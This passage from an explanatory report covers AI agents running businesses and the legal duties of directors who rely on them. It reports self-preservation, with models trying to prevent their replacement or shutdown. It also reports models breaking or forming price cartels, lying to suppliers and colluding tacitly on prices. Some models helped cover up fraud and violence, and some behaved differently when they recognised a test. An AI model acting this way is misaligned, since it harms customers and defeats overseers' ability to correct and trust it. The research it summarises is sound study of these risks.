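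Over all its games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Forming these price cartels was a more serious problem than breaking them, because a member that breaks a cartel usually helps customers. TechRepublic writes that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later proposed minimum prices and a division of products anyway.

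Days before these results became public, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both findings could be right if Anthropic's own tests included few situations where deceit is as profitable as it is in a price war. A company that wants an AI system to set prices should therefore test it on pricing decisions rather than rely on a general honesty score.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, which the company keeps for internal use. In the Arena, Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 5.5's results are more encouraging. Unlike Opus 5, it never took part in a cartel, though it continued to lie to suppliers.

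### High prices without an agreement

The Arena's cartels began with emails, which an investigator could find. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI agents would keep prices high if they could not communicate. Two competing companies each had an agent built on GPT-4 set their prices. In each of 300 rounds, the agents set prices at the same time, saw both prices and their own sales and profits, and then wrote notes for the next round. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperating with the competitor or that the competitor was also a machine.

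Sales followed a formula like the one in CEO Arena. If each product costs $1 to make, company *i* sells

*qᵢ* = 100 × exp[(2 − *pᵢ*)/0.25] / (1 + Σ exp[(2 − *pₖ*)/0.25])

units at price *pᵢ*, where the sum covers both companies. When both charge $1.47, each earns about $22 a round, and neither can gain by changing its price alone. Economists treat this as the competitive level. When both charge $1.92, each earns about $34, which is the most they can make together. But either company could then cut its price to $1.66 and earn about $41, leaving its rival with $20. High prices last only if both companies resist that temptation, usually because each expects the other to retaliate.

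Fish and colleagues had AI agents set prices in a simulated market, which they ran 21 times with each of two instructions. Prices settled above the competitive level under both. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning that AI systems reach such prices even though no one designed them to collude.

The two instructions differed by only a few lines. One told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". A manager could write either without thinking about competition law. Yet the first led to much higher prices, sometimes even above $1.92, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. Agents that had not received the remark about lower prices still gave the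 right answer when the researchers asked, so the remark seems to have changed which options the agents paid attention to.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of the finished runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged about 4 cents more than it had originally. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. Planning to avoid a price war therefore raises prices, but this 4-cent effect explains only part of the 45-cent difference between $1.47 and $1.92.

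Actual retaliation was mild. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first instruction cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and an agent with the second by about a fifth of a cent. That would hardly deter a competitor who calculated carefully. The agents seem to have kept prices high because they expected to be punished for cutting them, although this rarely happened.

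Prices also stayed high when the researchers added random changes in demand, made the companies unequal, gave them different pricing agents, or used the much newer GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found related behaviour in a market where companies choose how much of several products to make. The agents divided up the products, so each faced less competition in its own part of the market. All of these markets are far simpler than a real one, where new competitors can enter and customers can bargain.

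A shopkeeper would have trouble noticing the problem. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it firmly said no. Several honest shopkeepers could each get that assurance, let ChatGPT set their prices, and end up overcharging customers. It is also unclear who would be held responsible for the higher prices, since competition law mainly targets agreements and nobody would have made one.

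### Spending customers' deposits and covering up crimes

Some tests involve a single decision with much higher stakes. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), named after the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, researchers at the Bank of Italy had language models play the chief executive of a financial firm who could use customers' money to repay the firm's debt. The models differed widely in how willing they were to do it. Regulation, expected profits and attitudes to risk influenced them as economic theory predicts. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that rules and penalties written into a model's instructions can have some effect, but developers have long since replaced the models tested.

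In a later experiment, *I must delete the evidence* (2026), 16 models acted as company agents with instructions to protect the company's profitability, and were then told to help cover up fraud and violence. Twelve models complied in at least half of their trials. Nine of those complied in at least 80% of trials, and seven did so systematically. The four that resisted were Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2. Sonnet 3.5 was one of the oldest models tested, so newer models are not necessarily safer.

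These rates do not show how often an AI executive would hide a crime in ordinary work, because the researchers were looking for a situation in which models fail. They developed the scenario on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and built the experiment around its readiness to cover up fraud and violence for profit. A company should know that such situations exist, but it should pay more attention to the differences between models, since all 16 were tested on the same scenario.

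In other tests, some models have also tried to prevent people from replacing them or shutting them down.

### Organisations made of several agents

Companies often split a large job among several AI agents, each with its own role. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team behaves as well as one agent built on the same model, using 12 tasks in which better business results conflicted with behaving well.

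In ten of the tasks, which Shen and colleagues based on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies, a simulated consultancy advised a client. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits from its loans, and a proposal could raise them by discriminating against some borrowers. The other two tasks were software projects. A news site wanted as many views as possible, and its false stories attracted more readers than its true ones. A hospital wanted to reduce costs, but treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home, and some of those sent home would have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

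The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times. For consulting, a language model graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For software, both scores came from the programs' results. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams got better business results than single agents but behaved worse. The table shows the difference between teams and single agents on a scale from 0 to 1, both for this experiment and for a repeat with the newer Opus 4.5.

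| Task | Business gain from using a team, Opus 4.1 | Ethics change, Opus 4.1 | Business gain, Opus 4.5 | Ethics change, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |

Refusals explain part of the consulting result. A single agent was more likely than a team to refuse the job, and refusing earned it a perfect ethics score and a poor business score. But when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, about 78% of the ethics difference remained. People who scored 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also rated the teams' proposals 0.38 to 0.72 lower on ethics.

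The proposed explanation is that agents overlook the ethical question when the work is divided. A manager agent splits the job into parts, and any concern it leaves out of an agent's instructions tends to be lost. Agents assigned to project revenue or search the web did only that, while a single agent that saw the whole problem always discussed the ethics. The pump maker's fifty purchasing agents would have the same problem, because they were told to cut costs but were not told to keep the valves safe.

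Some agents in the consultancy objected. The others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents that had no objections. In one run of the news project, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but it approved the plan without comment. If a board hears that "a second agent reviewed every decision", it should ask what the reviewer was told to look for.

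Changing the team's structure made little difference across 90 designs, and simple forms of review did not close the gap in behavior between teams and single agents. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 closed most of the gap in two of the three settings, but the team's business advantage also nearly vanished there, as the table shows. With Opus 4.1, much of what a team added seems to have come from proposals that a single agent would not have made. In the third setting, the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in teams, but the gap stayed the same.

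Shen and colleagues found a similar gap with Claude Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. All of these models are now old, but a company that plans to use a team of agents still has to test them together, because good results for each agent alone do not guarantee good results as a team.

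### Whether the models knew it was a test

Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes all of these results harder to interpret. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had read the paper about Vending-Bench and recalled that the simulator gives each product a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was a test question. It was partly right, since Andon Labs does build such difficulties into the simulation. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished 12th.

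Recognising a test can also improve a model's conduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The study took a few days and used one task unrelated to running a business, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

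In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic does not report whether this made the model behave better or worse.

Business tests could understate or overstate the danger if a model detects that it is being tested. It may behave better than it would at work, in which case the tests understate the danger. But a model that treats Vending-Bench as a game may lie to an imaginary supplier more readily than to a real one, in which case the test overstates it. The price experiments suffer least from this problem because setting a high price doesn't look like cheating, so an agent has little reason to behave differently when tested.

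### Pressure for profit and the human comparison

The tests' instructions can't fully explain why models broke rules, because Astra received the same instructions as the others and did not lie. Some of the instructions do set a goal too incomplete for any sensible owner to give a manager. Those in Vending-Bench say that only the bank balance counts, and those in the cover-up experiment say to protect profits. But Fish and colleagues used an instruction that any shopkeeper might write, and Luna had a similar one in a real shop. Such pressure is common enough in business that a model should be able to withstand it.

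Human managers break rules too, often for the same reasons. Shen and colleagues based their consulting tasks on enforcement actions that all involved companies run by people. These cases show that such misconduct happens, but not how often, because the researchers chose cases in which regulators had already accused someone. People graded the proposals, but the researchers did not ask human consultants to write any. Vending-Bench also ranks models against each other, so it cannot show whether a human manager with $500 and the same instructions would lie to fewer suppliers.

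Only Fish and colleagues compare their results with evidence about human managers, and the comparison is indirect. They cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, which found that managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Less skilled managers overestimated the gains from undercutting, started more price wars and earned lower profits. If that is right, the pricing agents behaved much like capable managers. Customers could still lose when a company hands its pricing to a capable model, because they currently benefit when managers cut prices too eagerly, and the company will stop making that mistake.

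## What directors owe when they rely on AI

Suppose the pump maker's AI executive agrees on minimum prices with a rival, as several models did in Vending-Bench Arena. The company will have to answer to the competition authorities, and its shareholders may then sue the directors for letting it happen. Petrin (2026) describes how harm to outsiders can lead to such claims against a company's own directors and officers. They cannot shift the blame to the software, because it owes no duties. A judge will look at what the directors read, asked and supervised. How much of this the law requires varies by country, and Delaware's courts penalise only serious failures.

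### How a Delaware court reviews a decision

Delaware's judges distinguish what directors ought to do from what a court will hold them liable for. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* calls the first the standard of conduct and the second the standard of review. Suppose the pump maker's directors rely on an AI adviser's valuation and buy the rival for $50 million, and it turns out to be worth $30 million. A shareholder's lawsuit would go roughly like this:

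1. She sues on the company's behalf, since the company lost the money. She must usually show first that the board could not fairly decide for itself whether to sue.
2. The court looks for conflicts of interest. If most of the directors stood to gain personally, they would generally have to prove that the purchase was fair to the company.
3. If they had no such conflict, the business judgment rule presumes that they acted properly. She must then prove that they were grossly negligent in how they informed themselves.
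4. If she cannot, the court leaves the decision alone unless it had no rational business purpose.
5. If she can, she may still recover nothing, because Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. The charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

The AI adviser matters mainly at the third step. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. He had arrived at the price largely by working out how much debt a buyer could repay, and no director asked how he had reached it. Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent. A board with an 80-page valuation from an AI adviser has far more documentation, but it could make the same mistake if no director asks what question the AI system was answering.

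The rule protects directors who dismiss a manager as well as those who buy a company. In *DSM Holdco v. Demoulas* (2026), a chief executive proved that he ran the business well, but the Delaware judge still upheld his dismissal because the directors had rationally concluded that his resistance to oversight threatened the company. A board could presumably switch off a profitable AI executive for the same reason.

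### The duty to oversee

The business judgment rule protects only decisions, so it does not protect directors who never thought about the AI executive's pricing. Delaware judges failures to supervise by a test from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors are liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Either failure counts as bad faith, so the company's charter cannot excuse it.

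In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder alleged that the board of Blue Bell Creameries had no system for overseeing food safety, with no committee for it and no regular discussion of it. Three people had died after eating the company's contaminated ice cream, and the Delaware Supreme Court let his case go ahead. A board that hands pricing to an AI executive and sees only monthly profits could be in a similar position, especially if cartel law is one of the company's main legal risks.

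However, the test is easy to satisfy formally. A monthly compliance report written by the AI executive itself is a reporting system, though a poor one, and courts seldom find bad faith in a poor system. Directors face more legal risk when they ignore warnings. For example, Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments. If monitoring software had sent that note to a real board and the directors had done nothing, a shareholder would have had written evidence for much of her case.

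The law firm Goodwin (2026) also applies these duties to the board's own tools, concluding that "AI can serve both duties but discharge neither". Directors who inform themselves through an AI system need to know something about how it works and where it fails. If the system selects and frames what they read, they also have to supervise it. The pump maker's directors might check their AI adviser by comparing its summaries with the full papers for a few meetings a year.

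### Whether an AI system counts as an expert

Directors cannot check everything themselves, so § 141(e) of the Delaware Code says they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers and employees, or committees of the board. The same protection covers advice from "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe it is within that person's expertise and the company chose that person with reasonable care. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over a Disney executive's severance pay, the Delaware Supreme Court explained that a shareholder can defeat this defence by showing, for example, that the directors didn't actually rely on the expert or that the expert's mistake was too obvious to miss.

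An AI system probably does not qualify as an outside expert because it is not a person, though no Delaware court appears to have decided this. Boards routinely rely on investment banks, but a bank studies the deal and signs an opinion about it. The vendor of a general-purpose model does neither, which weakens any argument that the vendor, as a legal person, was the real adviser. Relying on an AI summary of company records is also risky, because the law protects reliance on the records and the summary may misstate them.

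The easiest way to keep the protection is to have an officer adopt the AI system's work. Suppose the finance chief uses an AI system to value the rival, checks the result and presents it to the board as her own valuation. The directors are then relying on an officer. If the AI system counted one large contract twice and she missed it, they are probably still protected, unless they had reason to think she had not checked. A director who asks a chatbot directly for a valuation has no officer to rely on.

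If a director loses this protection, the shareholder would still have to prove gross negligence to hold the director liable. A director who read the papers, questioned management and also consulted a chatbot was hardly grossly negligent. Whether AI is an "expert" matters most when a director did little besides consult it.

### Stricter rules in Australia

Australia's Corporations Act requires more of directors. Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, goes through its main provisions in his May lecture, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*.

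| Question | Delaware | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| How careless must a director be? | Grossly negligent | Less careful than a reasonable director in the same position (s. 180(1)) |
| Who has to prove that the business judgment rule applies, or does not? | The shareholder has to overcome it | The director has to establish it, on current authority (s. 180(2)) |
| On whom may directors rely? | Officers, employees, committees, outside experts | Much the same people (s. 189) |
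| What must they do with the advice? | Rely on it in good faith | Also assess it independently |
| To whom may they delegate? | Officers, committees and others, with some powers reserved | A committee, a director, an employee or "any other person" (s. 198D) |
| Who usually sues? | Shareholders | The regulator, which can seek fines and bans |

The Australian business judgment rule requires a director to act in good faith and without a material personal interest, to inform herself as far as she reasonably thinks appropriate, and to rationally believe that the decision is best for the company. Courts have held that she must consciously make a judgement, and that her belief is rational if some arguable reasoning supports it, even if that reasoning is unconvincing. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could use the rule as a defence.

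One reason he gives is that nobody can see how such a system reached its answer. This is less persuasive for a language model that explains its recommendation. The explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation, but a director who tests it and agrees with it has her own reasons for the decision. She doesn't have those reasons if she reads only the recommendation.

Section 189 presumes that a director's reliance on advice was reasonable if she believed on reasonable grounds that her source was competent, relied on the advice in good faith and assessed it independently. The source must be a person. Bell doubts that anyone can independently assess advice when its data and reasoning are unknown, but directors cannot directly observe a human valuer's reasoning either. They check the valuer's figures, assumptions and comparable sales, and they could check the same things in an AI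 valuation. Unlike an AI system, the valuer has a reputation and perhaps a licence to lose, which gives directors some assurance before they check anything.

Delegation works similarly. Section 198D lets directors delegate any of their powers unless the company's constitution provides otherwise, but only to people, so they cannot delegate to an AI system. If they delegate to an employee, s. 190 makes them responsible for what he does unless they reasonably believed that he was reliable and competent and would respect directors' duties. A board might let a treasurer invest spare cash, and he might follow whatever an AI system recommends. Bell asks whether that is in effect an unlawful delegation to the AI system. Even if it isn't, the directors would have to explain why they thought the treasurer competent to use the system.

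He suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI in a report or recommendation, how they obtained and checked the output, and whether they consider it reliable. This would take little effort and give directors something specific to ask about. But managers may soon use AI in every report, and then the board would learn nothing from being told only that AI was used, so the useful part of the disclosure is how managers checked the output.

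### ASIC v Bekier

The first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI arose from events at Star Entertainment, a casino company, that did not involve AI. Star had dealt with junkets, businesses that bring in wealthy gamblers, despite signs of links to crime. It had also let customers gamble with Chinese bank cards, which the card issuer prohibited, and had sent its own bank misleading statements about the practice. In December 2022 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, sued 11 current and former directors and officers for breaching their duty of care.

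On 5 March 2026, Justice Michael Lee found in *ASIC v Bekier* that Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, and Paula Martin, the chief lawyer, had breached their duties. He dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors. According to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), he later fined Bekier $700,000 and Martin $400,000 and banned them from managing companies for six and seven years respectively. Both appealed on 14 July.

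The non-executive directors won because they were entitled to rely on Bekier and Martin to bring serious risks to the board, and neither did. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* notes that some of the relevant facts were in the board papers, but in appendices or in mild language. ASIC could not show that the directors had reason to stop trusting management.

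Lee's remarks on AI arose from the size of those papers. He described the modern board pack as "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of summaries (quoted in AICD's *AI and board reporting*). Directors cannot excuse themselves by saying there was too much to read, so he considered what might help them. *AI in the boardroom* (2026), from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, reports that he saw "nothing objectionable" in using AI on board materials. But he wanted its use to be "controlled and transparent", under a policy the board had formally adopted, and criticised boards that "wink at informal 'shadow' use" by individual directors. He also wrote, in a passage quoted by Johnson Winter Slattery (2026), that technology may help a director understand the papers, but "it cannot displace judgment".

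The judge's remarks about AI did not affect the outcome of the case. The misconduct largely predated ChatGPT, and ASIC had not accused anyone of misusing AI. Such remarks do not bind later courts, though they carry some weight. Bell endorsed some of them in his lecture, which is not binding either.

The facts suggest a problem that the remarks do not resolve. An AI system told to search Star's board papers for legal risks might well have found the passages in the appendices. Finding them would have helped the company, but it could have hurt the directors in court, because a warning from the system would have given them a reason to stop relying on management. The court's summary of the judgment, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*, treats as irrelevant what an officer might have done with information he did not have.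 A cautious lawyer might therefore advise directors not to run the search, which would protect the directors but be bad for everyone else.

### WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber

In another 2026 dispute, two directors did follow an AI system's advice. Lanmar, a private Australian company, had three equal shareholders. Martin Drebber controlled one and Drew Landes another. Drebber and a fellow director, O'Connor, wanted to remove Landes and asked ChatGPT how. ChatGPT treated this as an employment law matter, as if they were disciplining an employee. According to The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*, Landes told them in writing that he was a director, not an employee, but they carried on.

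Landes's company sued under s. 232 of the Corporations Act, which protects shareholders from oppression, meaning that a company's affairs are run unfairly to some of its owners. Justice Ashley Black of the New South Wales Supreme Court found that Drebber and O'Connor had oppressed Landes. He wrote that "ChatGPT did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" and noted that they had taken no legal advice. The Lawyer Mag says the court ordered them to sell the firm, while Sladen Legal's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* describes a forced sale of shares on the open market. For a small private company, the two may have much the same effect.

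Drebber and O'Connor were at fault for continuing after Landes objected, because the objection gave them a specific reason to doubt ChatGPT's advice. A careful director would have stopped at that point, whoever had given the advice. Using ChatGPT was not itself wrong, and the two directors would have lost just as surely if they had followed a textbook on dismissing staff. A lawyer would probably have asked at the start whether Landes owned shares, and the answer would have changed the advice. A newer model's response might include the same question.

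### Fortis Advisors v Krafton

The best-documented case of a chief executive using AI to plan a major decision comes from Delaware. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean video game company, bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio that made *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised up to $250 million more as an **earnout**, an extra payment that depends on how the business performs after the sale. Once the studio's revenue over its best four quarters passed $69.8 million, Krafton would owe the sellers $3.12 for each additional dollar of revenue.

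Krafton therefore lost money whenever its own studio did better. In spring 2025 its finance team forecast that *Subnautica 2* would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million, which implies revenue of about $131 million. Krafton would owe more than three dollars for each dollar of the last $61 million or so. It could avoid most of the payment if the game came out too late to count, but the contract gave the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, operational control, including over launches, as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious reasons such as deliberate dishonesty.

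Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, sets out what happened next:

1. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". On 2 June his head of corporate development warned him that dismissing the three would probably not cancel the earnout and might lead to a lawsuit.
2. Kim asked ChatGPT, which also told him that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.
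3. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a lower payment or take over the studio.
4. He then asked what to do if negotiations failed. ChatGPT wrote a strategy that included telling fans that quality came first, locking down the studio's access to the platforms that sold its games, and preparing legal materials.
5. Over the next month Krafton carried out most of the strategy. It posted a message on the studio's own websites, took control of its account on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, and sent the founders a legal letter.
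6. On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three, saying that they wanted to release the game too early.

After the sellers' representative sued, Krafton changed its explanation, saying that the founders had stepped back from their jobs and that all three had copied company files. Will rejected both reasons as pretexts because Krafton had long known about and accepted the founders' reduced roles, and all three had downloaded the files to protect the studio's work. In March 2026, she held that Krafton had broken the contract by dismissing them without cause and taking control.

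Money alone would not have restored control of the launch, so Will put Gill back in charge and barred Krafton from using the studio's board to get around him. She did not reinstate the founders, because the contract required only one of the three to remain in charge. She extended the earnout period by the 258 days Gill had been out, from 31 December 2025 to 15 September 2026, and the sellers could extend it by six more months. She left damages for a second stage.

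No court reached that stage. Krafton announced on 1 July 2026 that the parties had settled, without disclosing the terms (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). According to *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* (Wilson), Gill stepped down again and the game's developers were to get larger bonuses. The March opinion is therefore the only ruling on what Krafton did.

The ruling is about a contract, and Will did not decide whether Kim had breached his duties to Krafton, whether he should have used ChatGPT, or whether its advice was careless. Krafton would still have broken the contract if Kim had thought of the plan himself. The business judgment rule did not help Krafton, because it protects directors against claims that they managed badly and does not excuse a company from keeping its promises. Kim had told a colleague that being a pushover might itself breach his fiduciary duty. A Krafton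 shareholder who thought the scheme wasted money would have to bring a different case, probably under Korean law.

The case is more informative about evidence. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. The court still learned of that conversation because he had complained to a colleague on Slack about ChatGPT's answer, and it had the full strategy because he had sent that to another colleague. Deleting a chat does little to hide it once its contents are in other people's messages, and a judge may hold the deletion against whoever did it.

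Bell cites these pages of the opinion as an example of how AI tends to agree with its user. The record only partly supports this, because ChatGPT's first answer was unwelcome and turned out to be correct. Its behaviour changed when Kim stopped asking whether he could avoid the payment and asked how to apply pressure. A lawyer might also have helped with the plan, but those conversations would often have been confidential, and she might have lost her licence for going too far.

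Directors should expect lawyers to request their AI chats through discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Bell foresees an "avalanche of discovery". Some directors will respond by using AI less, or by choosing tools that erase their records after each meeting. But the records can also help an honest director. A log showing that she asked the AI what was wrong with a proposed purchase, and then put the answers to management, is better evidence of care than minutes recording that "the board discussed the matter".

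### Which decisions a board may delegate

A board may delegate a great deal if it does so deliberately. In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), two oil companies planning a merger had let an engineering firm determine the value of their reserves. Delaware's Supreme Court held that an informed decision to delegate is itself a business judgement. The pump maker's directors could argue by analogy that they may adopt an AI system's estimate of the rival's sales if they chose the system carefully and knew its record. However, the engineers were an established firm doing a well-defined technical task, and deciding whether to buy the rival at all is not that kind of task.

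Delaware's statute reserves a few decisions for the full board and leaves most of the rest open.

| Decision in a Delaware company | Who can take it | What an AI system may do |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, stock orders, routine hiring | Officers and their staff | Act on an officer's authority |
| Buying a company for cash | Board, or officers within limits it sets | Find, value and negotiate |
| Issuing new shares | Board, or a "person or body" within a maximum number, minimum price and deadline | Recommend |
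| Approving a merger that needs a shareholder vote | Full board | Analyse and draft |
| Changing the bylaws | Shareholders, or the full board if the charter allows | Draft |
| Supervising management | Board, with help from its committees | Search for problems and report them |

The rule on new shares is a useful model for AI executives, even though software is not a "person or body". Under that rule, the board sets the limits and delegates only the choices within them. A board could likewise set an AI executive's maximum price change, monthly spending limit and list of permitted suppliers, and revise them every quarter.

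The main restriction is that directors cannot give up their own judgement. In *Ownership and Trust*, Langenbucher (2025) bases her proposed test for AI-assisted board decisions on the premise that the law treats directors' decisions differently from those of officers and employees. An officer may let software set a thousand prices without looking at them, but the law requires a director to decide personally how to vote. In the Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the judge applied this principle to company accounts, holding that directors may delegate the preparation of the accounts but must understand what they approve.

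A board can also give up its judgement by promising in advance to obey an AI system. The venture fund that appointed VITAL is an example. Bell reports that VITAL was only an observer, contrary to the account that it had voting rights. But the fund's managing director said the board had agreed not to make "positive investment decisions without corroboration by Vital". That gave the program a veto, which Bell finds hard to reconcile with how a board should decide collectively. The arrangement is less troubling if directors can drop it at any meeting, as they presumably could. A vendor contract that bound them for five years would be much worse.

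### Whether directors could have a duty to use AI

Some scholars think that directors may one day breach their duty by not using AI. Directors must inform themselves before they decide, and AI makes more information available at a lower cost. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, argue that this heightens the duty to be informed. Möslein has suggested elsewhere that this duty may become one to obtain an AI system's predictions. Bell quotes Patrick O'Malley, who expects courts to ask whether directors used every AI tool that could have added something.

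Courts in other areas of law have required precautions before they became common practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the American coast. Most tugs did not yet carry radios for this purpose, but the court held the owners liable because a radio was cheap and an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A shareholder could make the same argument against a board that missed a warning on page 900 of its papers when software could have found it in a minute.

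Bell accepts that directors who base decisions on large amounts of data may increasingly benefit from checking their views with AI. But he thinks boards should ask only whether they have enough reliable information. Requiring them to search all digital information would be too prescriptive, in his view, because they often have to decide quickly. Delaware's courts have similarly treated how much information to gather as itself a business judgement.

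The analogy with radios is also limited, because a weather report was plainly better than none, whereas an AI adviser's recommendation may be worse than the directors' own view. In So's experiment, instructing models to maximise profit made them less likely to recommend telling the board about workplace dangers. A court should want good evidence that a tool improves decisions before penalising directors for not using it, and no such evidence exists for recommendations on acquisitions or strategy.

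A duty to use AI is more plausible for narrow tasks whose results directors can check, such as searching board papers for contradictions or comparing this year's forecast with earlier ones. If the software flags a passage wrongly, a director loses five minutes. Such a duty would also remove the advantage that *Bekier* seems to leave to directors who don't look, because a director could no longer defend herself by saying she had not run the search.

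Australia is more likely than Delaware to recognise such a duty first. Its courts judge directors by what a reasonable director would do, so the standard rises as more boards adopt a tool. In Delaware, a board that kept reading its papers in the usual way would hardly be grossly negligent, and the company's charter would probably protect the directors from damages anyway. Adoption is still uneven. In a 2025 survey of 638 American directors by the accounting firm PwC, which Bell cites, 35% said their boards had made AI part of their oversight work.

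Directors' existing duty to think for themselves becomes more important as AI improves. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that directors will then inquire less, but their legal duty stays the same. A director with an excellent AI adviser must still understand the purchase she votes for, even if all of the adviser's recommendations that year have been right.

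## Who is liable when an AI system's decision causes harm

Directors owe care and loyalty to their own company, so a customer whom the company overcharges needs a separate legal claim. Suppose the AI executives of the pump maker and a rival agree by email not to sell a standard pump for less than $1,200, and no human at either company reads the emails. The price would otherwise have been $1,000. Over the next year the pump maker sells 50,000 pumps, and its customers overpay by $10 million.

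The customers might seek compensation from the pump maker, its directors, the firm that configured the AI executive, or the developer of the underlying model. A prosecutor could consider charging the same four but would have to prove more than the customers would.

### The company

The pump maker is the obvious defendant because it received the money. Under the Sherman Act, the customers must prove that it agreed with a competitor to fix prices, that they paid more as a result, and roughly how much more. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. If they succeed, they recover three times their loss, which here is $30 million.

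The emails are good evidence of an agreement. The pump maker would have trouble arguing that its AI executive cannot agree on a price with a rival if it must pay a steel supplier because the same software accepted an offer. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors support this view by comparing a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the company's control.

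American courts have so far dealt mainly with pricing software that competitors share. On 29 July 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit allowed a lawsuit over room rates at Atlantic City casino-hotels to continue. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim past the earliest stage. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave the software company Cendyn their current private data on prices and occupancy, received recommendations based on that data, and usually followed them. Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the allegations were true or the software was unlawful.

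A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels. Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) explains that the hotels' contracts with Cendyn did not oblige them to charge any particular rate, and that nobody had alleged they exchanged confidential prices through the software. In *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, Kully and Kadoura (2026) see an emerging consensus that claims can proceed if competitors pooled private data. Such claims can be expensive even without a verdict. LexBlog reports that 26 landlords accused of using RealPage's rent-setting software agreed to pay $141.8 million.

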